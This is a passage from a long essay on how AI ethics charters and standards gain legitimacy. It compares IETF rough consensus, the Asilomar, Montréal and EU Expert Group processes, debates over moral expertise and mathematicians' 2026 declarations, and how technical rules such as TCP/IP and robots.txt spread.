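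The phrase comes from a 1992 talk by the engineer Dave Clark, who said that the IETF rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains what rough consensus requires. A chair should ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" and then ask for reasons, rather than asking who likes a design, because engineers will always have favourites. The group must then either change the design or explain why the objection isn't worth fixing. If the group has done that properly, the chair can go ahead over the objection, and the objector can appeal.

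Head counts are not supposed to decide whether the IETF has reached rough consensus. Resnick holds that a hundred people for and five against may fall short of it, while five for and a hundred against may still achieve it, so a company can't win just by sending a hundred employees. But much depends on the chair, as at ISO, and Resnick admits that the IETF's practice had drifted towards something hard to tell from voting.

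The "running code" half of the slogan is harder to apply to AI ethics. Engineers can test their arguments independently by building two programs and seeing whether they exchange data, but no comparable test shows whether a clause on human dignity is correct. Rough consensus also relies on separating real technical faults from matters of taste, and people who disagree about ethics often disagree about which objections are which. One drafter may consider a ban on emotion recognition essential while another considers it a personal preference, and a chair can't settle that disagreement with technical knowledge.

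Practical clauses, by contrast, can be tried out before publication. The campaign group could ask three hospitals to try its rule on diagnostic models, and could then report what the tests cost and which faults they caught.

### How three sets of AI principles came about

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, invited more than a hundred people to the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most were AI researchers, and the others came from industry, law, economics and philosophy. The institute had condensed recommendations from existing reports into a list of candidate principles. Attendees commented on the list before they arrived, discussed it in small groups, and then took a final survey. The institute kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of attendees supported.

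Even a 90% threshold measures agreement only among the people the organisers chose. A group of nurses and data labellers might have approved a rather different list by the same margin.

The Université de Montréal consulted the public before finishing its AI ethics declaration. In November 2017 it released a preliminary version with seven values, and during 2018 more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders discussed it, many of them at workshops on imagined cases set in 2025. The final Montréal Declaration of December 2018 had ten principles, and the additions included solidarity and sustainable development. These were among the themes that Jobin and colleagues found least often in their 84 documents, which is some evidence that the workshops raised concerns that other drafters tend to leave out. The university's team still chose the starting values and wrote the final text, and most participants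 were self-selected.

The European Commission created the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and gave it its task, so the group was not self-declared in the strict sense. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the group's work in unusual detail. Smuha coordinated the group at the Commission, so she is well informed but not neutral.

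After an open call, the Commission selected 52 experts from 28 countries. They came from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations, among others. The group published a draft in December 2018, received comments from more than 500 people and organisations over six weeks, and issued its final guidelines in April 2019, along with a summary of the criticisms and the group's responses.

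| | Asilomar Principles | Montréal Declaration | Expert Group's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Over 100 invited attendees | Over 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders | 52 appointed members, over 500 commenters |
| Agenda | Organisers, using existing reports | University team, starting from seven values | The Commission, which asked for non-binding guidelines |
| Public draft | None before the final survey | About a year before the final text | Under four months before the final text |
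| Objections | Discussion among attendees | Workshops, with published reports | Published summary of criticisms and responses |
| Decision | Support from 90% of attendees | University team | Consensus, with a right to written dissent |

None of the three gave outsiders an appeal of the kind that ISO and the IETF provide.

The choice of agenda mattered most in the European case. Some commenters objected that the guidelines would not be binding. Smuha replies that they were complaining to the wrong people, because the Commission had already decided this in the drafting group's mandate. She is right, but this means that the public could comment on every sentence of the guidelines and had no say, through that consultation, in whether they should be binding. Smuha also notes that two months later the same group recommended that the EU consider binding rules, and the guidelines went on to influence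 the AI Act.

### The missing red lines

One of the 52 experts, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in the month they appeared. He had worked on "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, industry representatives and other members who wanted a more positive document insisted on dropping the term "red lines", and the published text referred only to "critical concerns". He also thought the group had far too few ethicists. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) lists similar complaints from campaign groups about industry's influence.

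The December 2018 draft already used the softer term. Members had made the change before the draft was public, so anyone who followed only the public consultation would have missed it. Publishing a draft lets the public see only what happens afterwards, which may be less important than what happened before.

Smuha's main defence is the group's rule that it should adopt documents by consensus, so that no stakeholder group could impose its views on the rest. She adds that opinions often did not divide by stakeholder group on some of the most disputed subjects, such as whether to mention the risks of artificial general intelligence (a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can).

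The defence answers the charge that industry dictated the text, but it doesn't answer Metzinger's criticism, because a rule that stops any group from imposing a clause also allows any sizeable group to keep one out. If members cannot agree on a prohibition, it is left out, as its opponents wanted.

Every member signed, including Metzinger, and nobody used the right to publish a dissent, but this doesn't prove that the objections had gone away. Resnick counts participants as agreeing only if they can live with a decision, not if they give in because they are tired of arguing. A signature doesn't show which of these happened. The guidelines note that members did not necessarily agree with every statement.

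The final text does contain something like a red line. After commenters asked what to do when principles conflict, the group added a section on trade-offs, which says that developers should not proceed with a system in that form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But that sentence doesn't mention any specific application, and a weapons manufacturer can always claim that its trade-off is acceptable.

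### Who can afford to attend

The IETF charges no membership fee and turns nobody away. Yet Simcoe, who classified participants by their e-mail addresses, found that the private sector's share rose from roughly 50% in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. Following a working group takes months of attention, and companies can pay people to do it.

Unver makes a similar complaint about the European bodies that write standards for the AI Act. Industry and technical experts typically dominate the work, while civil society's participation is limited and uneven, and often depends on resources. Unver thinks this also shifts discussion toward technical feasibility and market needs and away from who gains or loses. Unver relies on democratic theory and earlier scholarship, not new data on who attended meetings, so the complaint is plausible as a description of the system but doesn't show that industry decided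 any particular clause.

A committee can have a large majority of company employees without being captured. At the IETF, companies often fought each other. Microsoft and AOL, for instance, each submitted proposals to a group on instant messaging while competing in that market. Such rivalry protects outsiders a little, because each company has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's design.

This protection may be weaker in AI ethics. Developers who compete fiercely over products could easily agree that outside testing should be optional, and their four-fifths share of the seats would then matter a great deal.

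### Whether consultation changes anything

The European guidelines show that drafters sometimes act on public comments. Besides the section on trade-offs, comments led to a clearer separation between legal and ethical duties, after several commenters complained that the draft blurred them. Commenters also objected to the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" and argued that the framework should cover any AI used in Europe, wherever its makers were based.

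The commenters agreed on most of these points. They disagreed about artificial general intelligence and about whether the tone was too gloomy or too cheerful, much as the members did. Consultation helped the group find faults it was willing to fix, but it couldn't settle the disputes that already divided the members.

Research on AI companies gives more support to the cynics. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) examined 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations and found that the reasons given for involving stakeholders included shifting power towards the people affected and letting the public monitor developers. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them, and found that in practice companies mainly involved stakeholders for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers or complying with rules. Kallina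 and colleagues also cite a review of 80 research articles about software projects with outside participants, most of which gave those participants no influence over the core objectives.

The study is about building AI systems, and 99 of the 130 respondents came from an online research panel, so it can't show how charter drafters behave. It does suggest that asking drafters what could still change, and what did, is more useful than asking how many people they consulted. Ten comments that led the drafters to rewrite a clause may count for more than five hundred received after every important choice was fixed. Where the drafts are public, anyone can compare them to see what changed.

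### What consensus costs

Drafters who take every objection seriously may need longer to finish a standard. Simcoe's 2012 study in the *American Economic Review* is the best-known attempt to measure this delay.

He starts with a model of a committee in which each member sponsors a design and only one design can win. Waiting gives designs time to improve. The wait becomes excessive only if the winner both gains something private, such as licence fees or a head start, and cannot cheaply compensate the losers. Losers then have a reason to keep arguing after the committee has found a design good enough for everyone.

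To test the model, Simcoe needed to separate this kind of quarrelling from ordinary slowness, such as a lazy chair or a difficult technology. The IETF happens to publish two sorts of document through the same procedure, official standards and papers that only inform. Companies have much less reason to fight over the informative papers, so these show how long the procedure takes without a serious conflict. In simplified form, he estimated

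*T* = *αS* + *βC* + *τ*(*S* × *C*) + other factors

where *T* is the number of days from first to last draft, *S* is 1 for a standard and 0 for an informative paper, and *C* is the percentage of the working group's e-mail domains that are commercial. The coefficient *τ* is the extra delay that each additional percentage point brings to standards but not to informative papers.

Simcoe used 2,601 drafts from the archives, dating from 1993 to 2003, that had been revised at least once. Published standards took 774 days on average and informative papers 595. His main estimate of *τ* was 7.8 days. Commercial participation grew by about 30 percentage points during the 1990s, so a typical standard took 30 × 7.8 = 234 days longer, or roughly eight months. Other versions of the calculation gave a *τ* between 5.4 and 12.3 days, or a delay of about five to twelve months. The method assumes that nobody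 fights over informative papers and that few authors move a controversial draft from one category to the other to escape a fight. Simcoe's checks suggest that such moves would make his main estimate too low.

In the main estimate, standards with academic or non-profit authors were delayed about five months longer. Simcoe attributes this to these authors having less to trade, since they cannot offer a patent licence or a favour in another committee. If he is right, a body that recruits more campaigners and academics without giving them bargaining power should expect slower work.

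European AI standards have been slow. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and Unver reports that several core standards were still unfinished and that the timetable had stretched into 2026, although that alone doesn't show that consensus caused the delay. The Expert Group, by contrast, had to finish in nine months and had no time to try out its practical checklist before publication, so the Commission organised a trial afterwards, with 50 day-long company interviews and two surveys.

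Simcoe measured delay, not whether compromise made the standards worse. For charters, dilution is probably a greater danger than delay. Suppose each of 52 members independently has a 95% chance of accepting a precise clause. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.95⁵², or about 7%. If each member has a 99.9% chance of accepting a vaguer version, the chance that all of them accept it rises to about 95%. These figures are not a forecast, because real members persuade each other and redraft, but redrafting often makes a precise clause vague.

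Under Asilomar's rule, the precise clause would do far better, passing about 99% of the time with 100 voters and a 90% threshold. Yet the Asilomar principles are not very precise, so the voting rule cannot be the only cause of vagueness. The organisers also wanted principles that would appeal to almost everyone, which encourages vague wording too.

### Why an invitation is not consent

Even if the process is cheap to join, the drafters answer every objection, and the text stays specific, the hospital director may still have no obligation to follow the standard.

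If some neighbours announce an open meeting to set rules for everyone's gardens, a householder who stays at home has not agreed to the rules. The neighbours gave her a chance to speak, but they had no right to make her choose between attending and obeying. The same is true of the director, and her case is stronger because there are so many AI charters that she could not attend every consultation that might concern her hospital, even if she did nothing else.

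An engineer who joins an IETF working group and accepts its rules is in much the same position as a member of an association who has agreed to its code. Someone who did not take part has at most a reason to read the resulting standard carefully, because it has survived criticism that a private draft never faced. That reason falls well short of a duty to follow the standard.

### Funding, balanced votes and published reasons

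Defenders of open drafting can accept most of this and propose repairs, such as paying for campaigners and patients who can't afford to attend. The WTO's principle on developing countries supports this, and the EU already funds organisations that represent consumers, workers and the environment in European standard-setting. Unver still finds participation limited and uneven, so the existing funding has not solved the problem, though it may have kept it from being worse. Funding also gives the funder some influence over who attends. Stix suggests that the Commission should directly select important groups that an open call misses, such as the European Network Against Racism.

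Another remedy is to weight the votes. In a body with 80 companies, 15 campaign groups and 5 trade unions, a simple count gives the companies 80% of the vote. If each of the three groups votes as a chamber with equal weight, as at the Forest Stewardship Council, the companies get a third of the vote. This removes the advantage of sending more people, but somebody has to choose the chambers. The choice was fairly obvious in forestry. With AI, the people affected include job applicants, patients and welfare claimants, and many of them belong to no organisation that could fill a seat. A company could set up a friendly association to fill it for them.

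The easiest remedy is to publish reasons. ISO's committees must respond to all comments, and Resnick expects a chair who overrides an objection to explain why. A charter's drafters can do the same without a budget or anyone's permission by printing the serious objections alongside their answers, including objections that members raised before the first public draft. Had the Expert Group done this, readers could have compared the cases for and against the red lines and judged whether Metzinger's opponents had an argument or only enough members to block him.

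## Expertise, standing and conflicts of interest of the authors

Metzinger's complaint that the European Expert Group had too few ethicists makes sense only if ethicists can contribute something to a charter that engineers and trade unionists cannot.

People who defend a charter by pointing to its authors may be making any of three claims. The first is that the authors have technical knowledge of how AI systems behave. The second is that they have *moral expertise*, meaning that they judge right and wrong more reliably than other people. The third is that they have *standing*, a right to speak for the people the charter affects. A list of signatories with professors' titles tends to suggest all three, though a professor of computer science may have only the technical knowledge.

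### What technical knowledge settles

Suppose outsiders test a hospital's diagnostic model, as the campaign group wants. They find that at its normal setting it misses 2 of every 100 cancers and sends 10 of every 100 healthy patients for a biopsy. At a stricter setting it misses 5 cancers and sends 3 healthy patients. The hospital director can't check these figures herself, but if the testers are competent, she has good reason to believe them.

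She can't choose a setting from the figures alone, because the choice depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy, and on who should bear the risk of each. The testers may have sensible views about this, but they didn't get them from studying the model, and the patients' views matter at least as much.

Charters often combine technical and ethical questions in one sentence. "Developers should test a model until its risks are acceptable" sounds like engineering advice. An engineer can say how to test the model, but which risks are acceptable is an ethical question, and a charter written entirely by engineers can settle it without anyone noticing.

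### Whether anyone is a moral expert

Philosophers may be able to answer the ethical half of the question if engineers can't. Lohmar, who thinks people have strong moral reasons to look for moral experts, credits Peter Singer with a prominent early argument, made in 1972, that such experts exist. Singer argued, roughly, that someone who knows the moral concepts, can spot a bad argument and has time to gather the facts should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages.

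The best argument for deferring to such a person is that mistakes harm other people. Suppose a hospital director, judging alone, would get 70 of 100 hard ethical cases right, and an adviser would get 90. If the director relies on her own judgement because she values making up her own mind, her patients suffer the consequences of 20 more mistakes.

But she has no way to find out that the adviser would get 90 right. She can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but to check a moral adviser's answers she would need to know the right ones already. She can't rely on agreement among philosophers either, because philosophers with the same training and information disagree about a great deal, and even if one of them is an expert, she can't tell which.

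Critics of moral expertise also argue that ordinary people already hold much of the evidence, because philosophers test their theories partly against common moral judgements and reject a theory that permits obvious cruelty. Some critics add that citizens of a democracy should work out their shared rules themselves, even if an expert could do it better. The two sides are closer than these arguments suggest, since few people claim that philosophers are complete moral experts and most allow that laypeople have some moral insight. In *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) blame the debate's lack of progress partly on how its participants understand expertise.

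The difficulty of identifying experts seems to be a decisive reason not to defer to them about charters, but it is no reason to leave philosophers out of the drafting. A philosopher can point out that two clauses conflict, or that "fairness" means one thing in the preamble and another in the rules. Readers can then check the point themselves, so they don't have to defer to her. Metzinger may therefore have been right that more ethicists would have improved the text, but this doesn't mean that their votes should have counted for more.

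### What one author can ask of readers

Even an expert whom everyone recognises has no general right to give orders. For example, a nutritionist who knows exactly what her neighbour should eat still has no right to decide what he eats.

Sometimes a single author publishes rules for AI, as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni did with three rules in 2017. Readers can judge the arguments for such rules on their merits. The author's reputation can reasonably persuade people to read the rules and to trust factual statements they can't check, but it doesn't oblige them to obey a rule they understand and still think is wrong.

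### Who may speak for others

An author has standing to speak for a group if its members chose her and can replace her, as union members can with their officers. Someone who shares the group's situation but wasn't chosen by it has a weaker claim. A nurse who uses a diagnostic model every day knows what nurses face, and a drafter should listen to her, but she can't commit other nurses to anything. Neither kind of standing extends to people outside the group.

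In 2026 mathematicians tried to claim standing as a profession. About 60 people from 10 countries, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians, met in September 2025 at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. A working group of 16 then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). They received comments from other mathematicians on an early draft and published the declaration on 2 June. They ask mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for the correctness of their results and credit only humans as authors. They also ask governments to regulate the AI industry.

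According to VU Amsterdam, more than two thousand scientists signed the declaration within a week, including seven winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. The declaration's *Signatories* page later listed 4,443 names, some from outside academic mathematics.

The drafters also won the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union (IMU). *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Columbia News) calls the IMU the only organisation that represents mathematicians from all countries. Its endorsement is about as close to a mandate as a self-declared standard can get, but still falls well short of one. Christoph Sorger, the union's secretary general, announced the endorsement in an IMU News editorial (IMU, 2026), writing that the union's executive and publishing committees had followed the drafting closely. He did not mention a vote of members, and he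 did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

The European Mathematical Society (EMS) came to the opposite decision, so a mathematician in Paris could reasonably wonder which of the two bodies had spoken for her. In the notice *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), the EMS executive committee called the declaration valuable but declined to endorse it. The committee explained that mathematicians held a wide range of views, that its own members had differed too, and that the discussion also needed to consider AI's opportunities.

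The drafters were fairly careful about the limits of their standing. They wrote that mathematicians have "recognized standing in academic and public policymaking" but no comparable role in companies' decisions. Their standing is strongest when they propose norms for their own journals and colleagues. When they call for regulation because of warfare and mass surveillance, they have the same standing as other citizens, plus some useful knowledge about what the systems can do.

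### The medallists' statement

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by treating such problems as a benchmark. They write that solving a problem is a means to understanding, and that a large number of proofs nobody has worked through could leave mathematicians understanding less.

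The medallists wrote the statement after discussing it among themselves for about a week. Tao regretted that they had no time for a consultation like Leiden's, which they thought would be too slow for the emergency. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. The seven medallists whom VU Amsterdam named as early signatories of the Leiden Declaration are all among the 25, so the two documents are less independent than they look.

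A Fields Medal is excellent evidence that its holder knows what a person learns from solving a hard problem. But the medallists also wrote about the goals of "the mathematical community", which includes tens of thousands of other people. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign their letter mainly for this reason. Gowers (2026) explained in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that some mathematicians want understanding because it helps them solve problems, others solve problems to gain understanding, and many are somewhere in between. He did not want to tell a large fraction of them, himself included, that their temperament was wrong, though he agreed that mathematics faced a crisis.

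Two less famous critics replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that ideas of understanding have always changed and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists about understanding but thought it naive to complain that companies have commercial aims. He faulted them for saying nothing about universities, which hire and promote people by counting papers, and argued that if output is a bad measure of mathematics, the profession should look at its own incentives first.

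These critics dispute which values the profession holds or ought to hold, and a medal can't settle that. None of them questions the medallists' knowledge of mathematics.

People outside the profession have an interest too. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (July), Gowers imagined a future in which AI solves most problems, computers check the proofs and a chatbot explains them well. He would be sad to lose his way of life, but doubted that people should resist this future just because a tiny fraction of the world's population enjoys doing mathematics slowly. An engineer who needs a theorem may not mind who proved it. Mathematicians can tell her what she would lose if nobody understood the proof, but they can't decide for her that the loss outweighs the benefit.

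### Funding, employment and control of the text

An author has a conflict of interest when she stands to gain or lose from what a document recommends, even if this doesn't affect her judgement.

Employment is the easiest conflict of interest to see. Nguyen's byline shows that he works for a company that the medallists' criticism covers. His argument might still be right, but a reader knows to check whether he has left anything out.

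Funding and favours are harder to see. Gowers disclosed that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, that the company has given him early access to some models and free access to its Pro models, and that it has never paid him. He added that he leads a research group on automatic theorem proving whose work AI has partly overtaken, which gives him a reason to dislike the technology. This is more useful than "no conflicts to declare" because readers can see interests that could bias him either way. Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before the medallists' statement, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, and later called it "that infamous advertisement".

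Another group of mathematicians dealt with such ties by excluding people who had them. In September, 42 Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about their extreme concern at the pace of AI development. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they state that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explained that the public often suspects that warnings about AI are company hype. The exclusion addresses that suspicion, but it also meant that Tao, a Fellow who supports the letter and has seen the technology from unusually close up, could not sign because of his collaborations with the industry.

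People who are independent of AI companies can also have conflicts of interest. Mathematicians could lose credit, jobs and research money to AI. The Leiden drafters want authorship reserved for humans, no training on papers without the authors' consent, and public support for research laboratories, all of which would protect mathematicians. These may still be good proposals. But all 16 drafters list university affiliations, so a reader who looks only for links to industry would miss this interest, which they probably all share.

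Control over the final text is the least visible conflict of interest. A company that pays for a charter may leave the wording to its authors or reserve the right to approve it, and the published document can look the same in both cases. It helps to know who could have deleted a sentence on the last day. Control also matters to signatories, even when there is no funder. Gowers had attended the Leiden workshop and agreed with most of the declaration, but he doubted the clause on human authorship. He pointed out that an OpenAI model had solved the unit-distance problem, and thought no human should get credit for the solution. Signing would have meant endorsing every clause, so he wrote an essay instead.

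### What developers know that outsiders don't

A good argument for including developers in writing a charter is that they have seen how their models fail in training and which tests catch the failures, while outsiders mostly see the finished product. Without developers, a charter could require an expensive test that detects nothing.

Some of this advantage exists only because companies keep information private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but more than a year passed before the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, according to Scientific American. Jim Portegies, who convened the Leiden working group, blamed commercial interest for such secrecy. Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, such as security, but it would be odd if keeping methods secret gave them more say over the rules.

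Drafters can use developers' knowledge without letting them make the decision. A developer can explain to the panel what a test costs and what it misses, answer questions, and leave before the vote. She could still mislead the panel, but other developers and former employees can contradict her if the panel invites them. The Leiden drafters ask that companies let employees and collaborators speak openly about corporate policies, which would make such witnesses easier to find.

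The other safeguards take little effort. Authors can sign their names, though about two-thirds of the documents in Corrêa and colleagues' sample don't name their authors. They can also disclose who paid them, who employs them and what access they receive, in as much detail as Gowers did. Readers who see a disclosure know to be careful, but not how much of the argument to discount, so a panel also needs members whose interests differ. For a declaration about mathematics, that might mean students and engineers as well as professors.

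Authors can also publish dissent. On his blog, Tao posted the statement and, six days later, Gowers's refusal to sign it. A charter's issuer could publish refusals on the page where it collects signatures.

### How users rank the principles

Another way to check a list written by experts is to ask other people what they care about. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* did this with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. The researchers took the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in their 84 documents and ran a discrete choice experiment, in which people chose between versions of medical, financial and educational AI systems that differed in their features. The researchers then inferred from the choices how much each feature mattered. Because choosing one feature can mean giving up another, it is harder to give an answer just because it sounds good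 than in a survey that asks whether privacy is important.

On average, users cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency. Experts' documents feature the same three, but mention privacy less often than responsibility or avoiding harm. Sustainability and solidarity ranked low both with users and in the documents. By contrast, both themes entered the final declaration after the Montréal workshops. The difference may come from the question, since a person choosing a banking app thinks about what she wants from it, while a citizen in a workshop discusses what people owe each other.

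The averages also obscure differences between participants. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by their pattern of choices, and the largest, 47% of the sample, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. Suppose these people choose a more private product half the time and everyone else chooses it 90% of the time. The whole sample then chooses it about 71% of the time, which looks like a moderate preference that hardly anyone has.

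The researchers call this group "ethically disengaged" and take its size as support for regulation. The label may be unfair, because someone who wants a responsible party to exist and expects regulators to handle the rest may think that privacy and fairness shouldn't depend on which product people choose.

Preferences also differed meaningfully between countries and between uses, so a single global ranking would misrepresent many people's preferences. But the experiment can't replace the experts' list with a better one. Participants chose among principles that experts had already written down, so they couldn't raise a concern missing from all 84 documents. They also chose as customers, so their choices may not reflect the concerns of people who are affected by AI systems but aren't the customers, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's system.

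## How standards gain adoption and what signatures show

The participants in that experiment chose between imaginary products. The issuer of a charter can often point to real choices, such as a list of signatories or of firms that use the document. The issuer can then argue that so many people would not have adopted a bad charter. The history of technical standards seems to support this argument. Almost every computer network now uses the Internet's protocols, although nobody elected the engineers who designed them.

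But people adopt technical standards mainly for a reason that hardly applies to charters.

### Why technical standards consolidate

A standard has a *network effect* if each user gains when other people use it too. A telephone that can reach a million people is more useful than one that can reach ten, even if the smaller network has clearer sound. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro modelled this effect in 1985, and W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 what happens when people adopt competing technologies one after another. In its simplest form, the model is:

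value to an adopter = own merit + (benefit per fellow user × number of users)

Suppose standard A has a merit of 5 and 10 users, standard B has a merit of 3 and 50 users, and each existing user adds 0.1 to a standard's value for a new adopter. A is then worth 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6 to her, and B is worth 3 + 0.1 × 50 = 8. She chooses B, although she thinks A is better designed. B's advantage in users cancels A's advantage in merit once B has 20 more users than A.

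Arthur's main point was that early accidents can decide which standard wins. Suppose half of all adopters rate A at 5 and B at 3, the other half rate them the other way round, and they arrive in random order. At first, everyone chooses their favourite. But each standard becomes more useful as it gains users, so once one is more than 20 users ahead, even people who prefer its rival join it, and its lead can only grow. With these numbers, that happens after about 440 adopters on average. Either standard could have won, so the loser's supporters would be wrong to conclude that it was worse. Without this network effect, both standards would keep their users indefinitely.

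Katz and Shapiro also stressed expectations. People care how large a network will become, so a standard can win partly because they expect it to. This is one reason sponsors like to announce famous supporters early.

### Why charters multiply

A company's diagnostic model doesn't work any better when another company signs the same charter. Each additional signatory therefore brings the others almost no benefit, and a charter's popularity does little to draw signatories away from an unpopular one.

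Signing one charter also doesn't prevent anyone from signing another. A hospital can easily sign five charters, whereas it would struggle to run its computers on two incompatible networks. If each signature brings good publicity worth 1 and takes staff time worth 0.2, the hospital gains 0.8 every time. Writing a new charter is similarly attractive because the issuer gets the credit, controls the wording, and doesn't have to persuade anyone to give up an old charter.

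Existing signatories have some influence on who signs next. A start-up would rather be listed beside a famous university than beside two unknown firms. This may help well-known charters grow, but it does little to reduce the number of charters.

Standards are more likely to consolidate when they are expensive to adopt. If every charter required a costly outside audit, companies would press their customers to accept a single certificate. AI is therefore likely to have fewer competing certification schemes than lists of principles.

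The web has seen a similar proliferation. *terms.txt* (2026) lists several small text files that website owners can publish to state facts or preferences, including humans.txt, ads.txt, llms.txt and ai.txt, and calls them "declarations with nothing behind them". *terms.txt* itself proposes another such protocol.

### How TCP/IP displaced OSI

In the 1970s, engineers in several countries were building computer networks that couldn't exchange data with each other. In 1977 British industry representatives proposed that ISO set up a committee to write common standards, and the project became known as Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Meanwhile, the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid a small community of contractors to develop TCP/IP, the protocols the Internet uses today.

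OSI had nearly all the official support, as IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* recounts. Large computer makers and governments in Europe, North America and Asia backed it. In 1985 the Defense Department itself accepted a recommendation to move from TCP/IP to OSI. Three years later the US Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to use OSI in all computers they bought after August 1990.

OSI also had the more open procedure. Any interested party could take part, and dozens of delegates from ten countries attended the first full meeting in 1978. Many of them had products to protect. Computer engineers wanted networks to send each packet of data separately, while telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as in a phone call. The committee included both designs, which made the standard larger and more complicated. Delegates even argued over whether to write "will comply" or "should comply".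 IEEE Spectrum concludes that this commitment to openness was the project's fatal flaw.

Anyone could implement TCP/IP for free, whereas equipment makers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO. ARPA also paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983, it stopped supporting the older protocol on its own network, so its contractors had to switch to stay connected.

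The network engineer Noel Chiappa thinks this history puts too much weight on committees. In *OSI*, a message to an Internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) argues that TCP/IP's head start in users was "really a Big Deal". In another message, which Fidelman (2013) quoted in his reply, Chiappa added that the average user just wanted to communicate and didn't care whose procedure was better, and that a lot of people were already on the Internet.

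The American purchasing order couldn't overcome that advantage. According to a history of the period quoted in *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022), the order covered only what agencies bought, and many network administrators resisted it and kept running TCP/IP, noting that the order didn't forbid them to. Another participant in the discussion recalled, without being certain, that the order had basically faded out by 1993.

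Merit alone may not explain why the Internet's practical design beat OSI, the official one. The Internet Hall of Fame (2015) comes close to crediting merit alone, blaming OSI's cumbersome committees and praising the Internet's open design and constant testing, but it exists to honour the people who built the Internet. Public money and official pressure helped both sides, since one part of the US government required OSI while another paid for its rival. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) gives more credit to companies such as 3Com and Cisco, which sold equipment to large organisations that urgently needed to connect their computers.

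The Internet's own engineers later had the same problem. In 1996 they defined IPv6, a successor to the main Internet protocol, but by 2013 it carried only about 1% of Internet traffic, according to IEEE Spectrum. Its share has grown a great deal since, but the IETF's approval clearly wasn't enough to make people switch quickly.

### How robots.txt spread without formal authority

The rule website owners use to keep out crawlers started with much less support than OSI or TCP/IP. A *crawler*, or robot, is a program that follows links from page to page and downloads what it finds, for example to build a search engine. In 1993 and 1994, some crawlers overwhelmed websites with requests. Martijn Koster, who ran a website himself, proposed that site owners put a text file called robots.txt at a fixed address, listing which crawlers should stay out of which parts of the site. A site owner needs only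 two lines to ask every crawler to avoid a folder.

*A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), published on The Web Robots Pages, describes a consensus between most crawler authors and other interested people on a mailing list. It states that no standards body backed the rule and that it is "not enforced by anybody". When Koster (1994) announced the rule on 3 July, he reported that most crawlers in operation used it or would support it soon.

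Koster submitted a draft version to the IETF in 1996, and it was due to expire the following June. He told eWeek in *No Bots Allowed!* that he didn't intend to push the rule through a standards group.

The rule probably spread because it took little work to follow and helped both sides. A crawler's author had to add only one download per site, and the crawler could then avoid traps such as endless folders that a server generates automatically. Search companies also needed the goodwill of the sites they indexed. As more sites added a file, crawler authors had more reason to read such files, which in turn gave more site owners a reason to write one. There were also few enough crawler authors to discuss the matter on one mailing list, whereas there are too many AI developers and users to do that.

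By 2019 about half a billion websites relied on the rule, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). Without an official text, developers interpreted unclear cases differently. Google, Koster and others wrote down how crawlers used the rule in practice and submitted the result to the IETF.

The IETF published the robots.txt protocol in September 2022 as Koster, Illyes and colleagues' *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a "Proposed Standard". The document settled details such as what a crawler should do when it can't reach the file, but it didn't create any power to make crawlers comply. Koster and his co-authors write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization".

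### Whether AI crawlers obey it

Search engines send visitors to websites, so site owners usually welcome search crawlers. AI companies collect pages to train models or to answer questions for users who may then never visit the site. Many owners responded by restricting AI crawlers. *terms.txt* reports that such restrictions were almost nonexistent in April 2023, but by April 2024 they covered more than 5% of the text in widely used training collections and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

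TollBit, a company that monitors bots and helps publishers charge for content, has published the most quoted figures on whether AI bots comply:

| Period | What TollBit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 3.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 13.26% |
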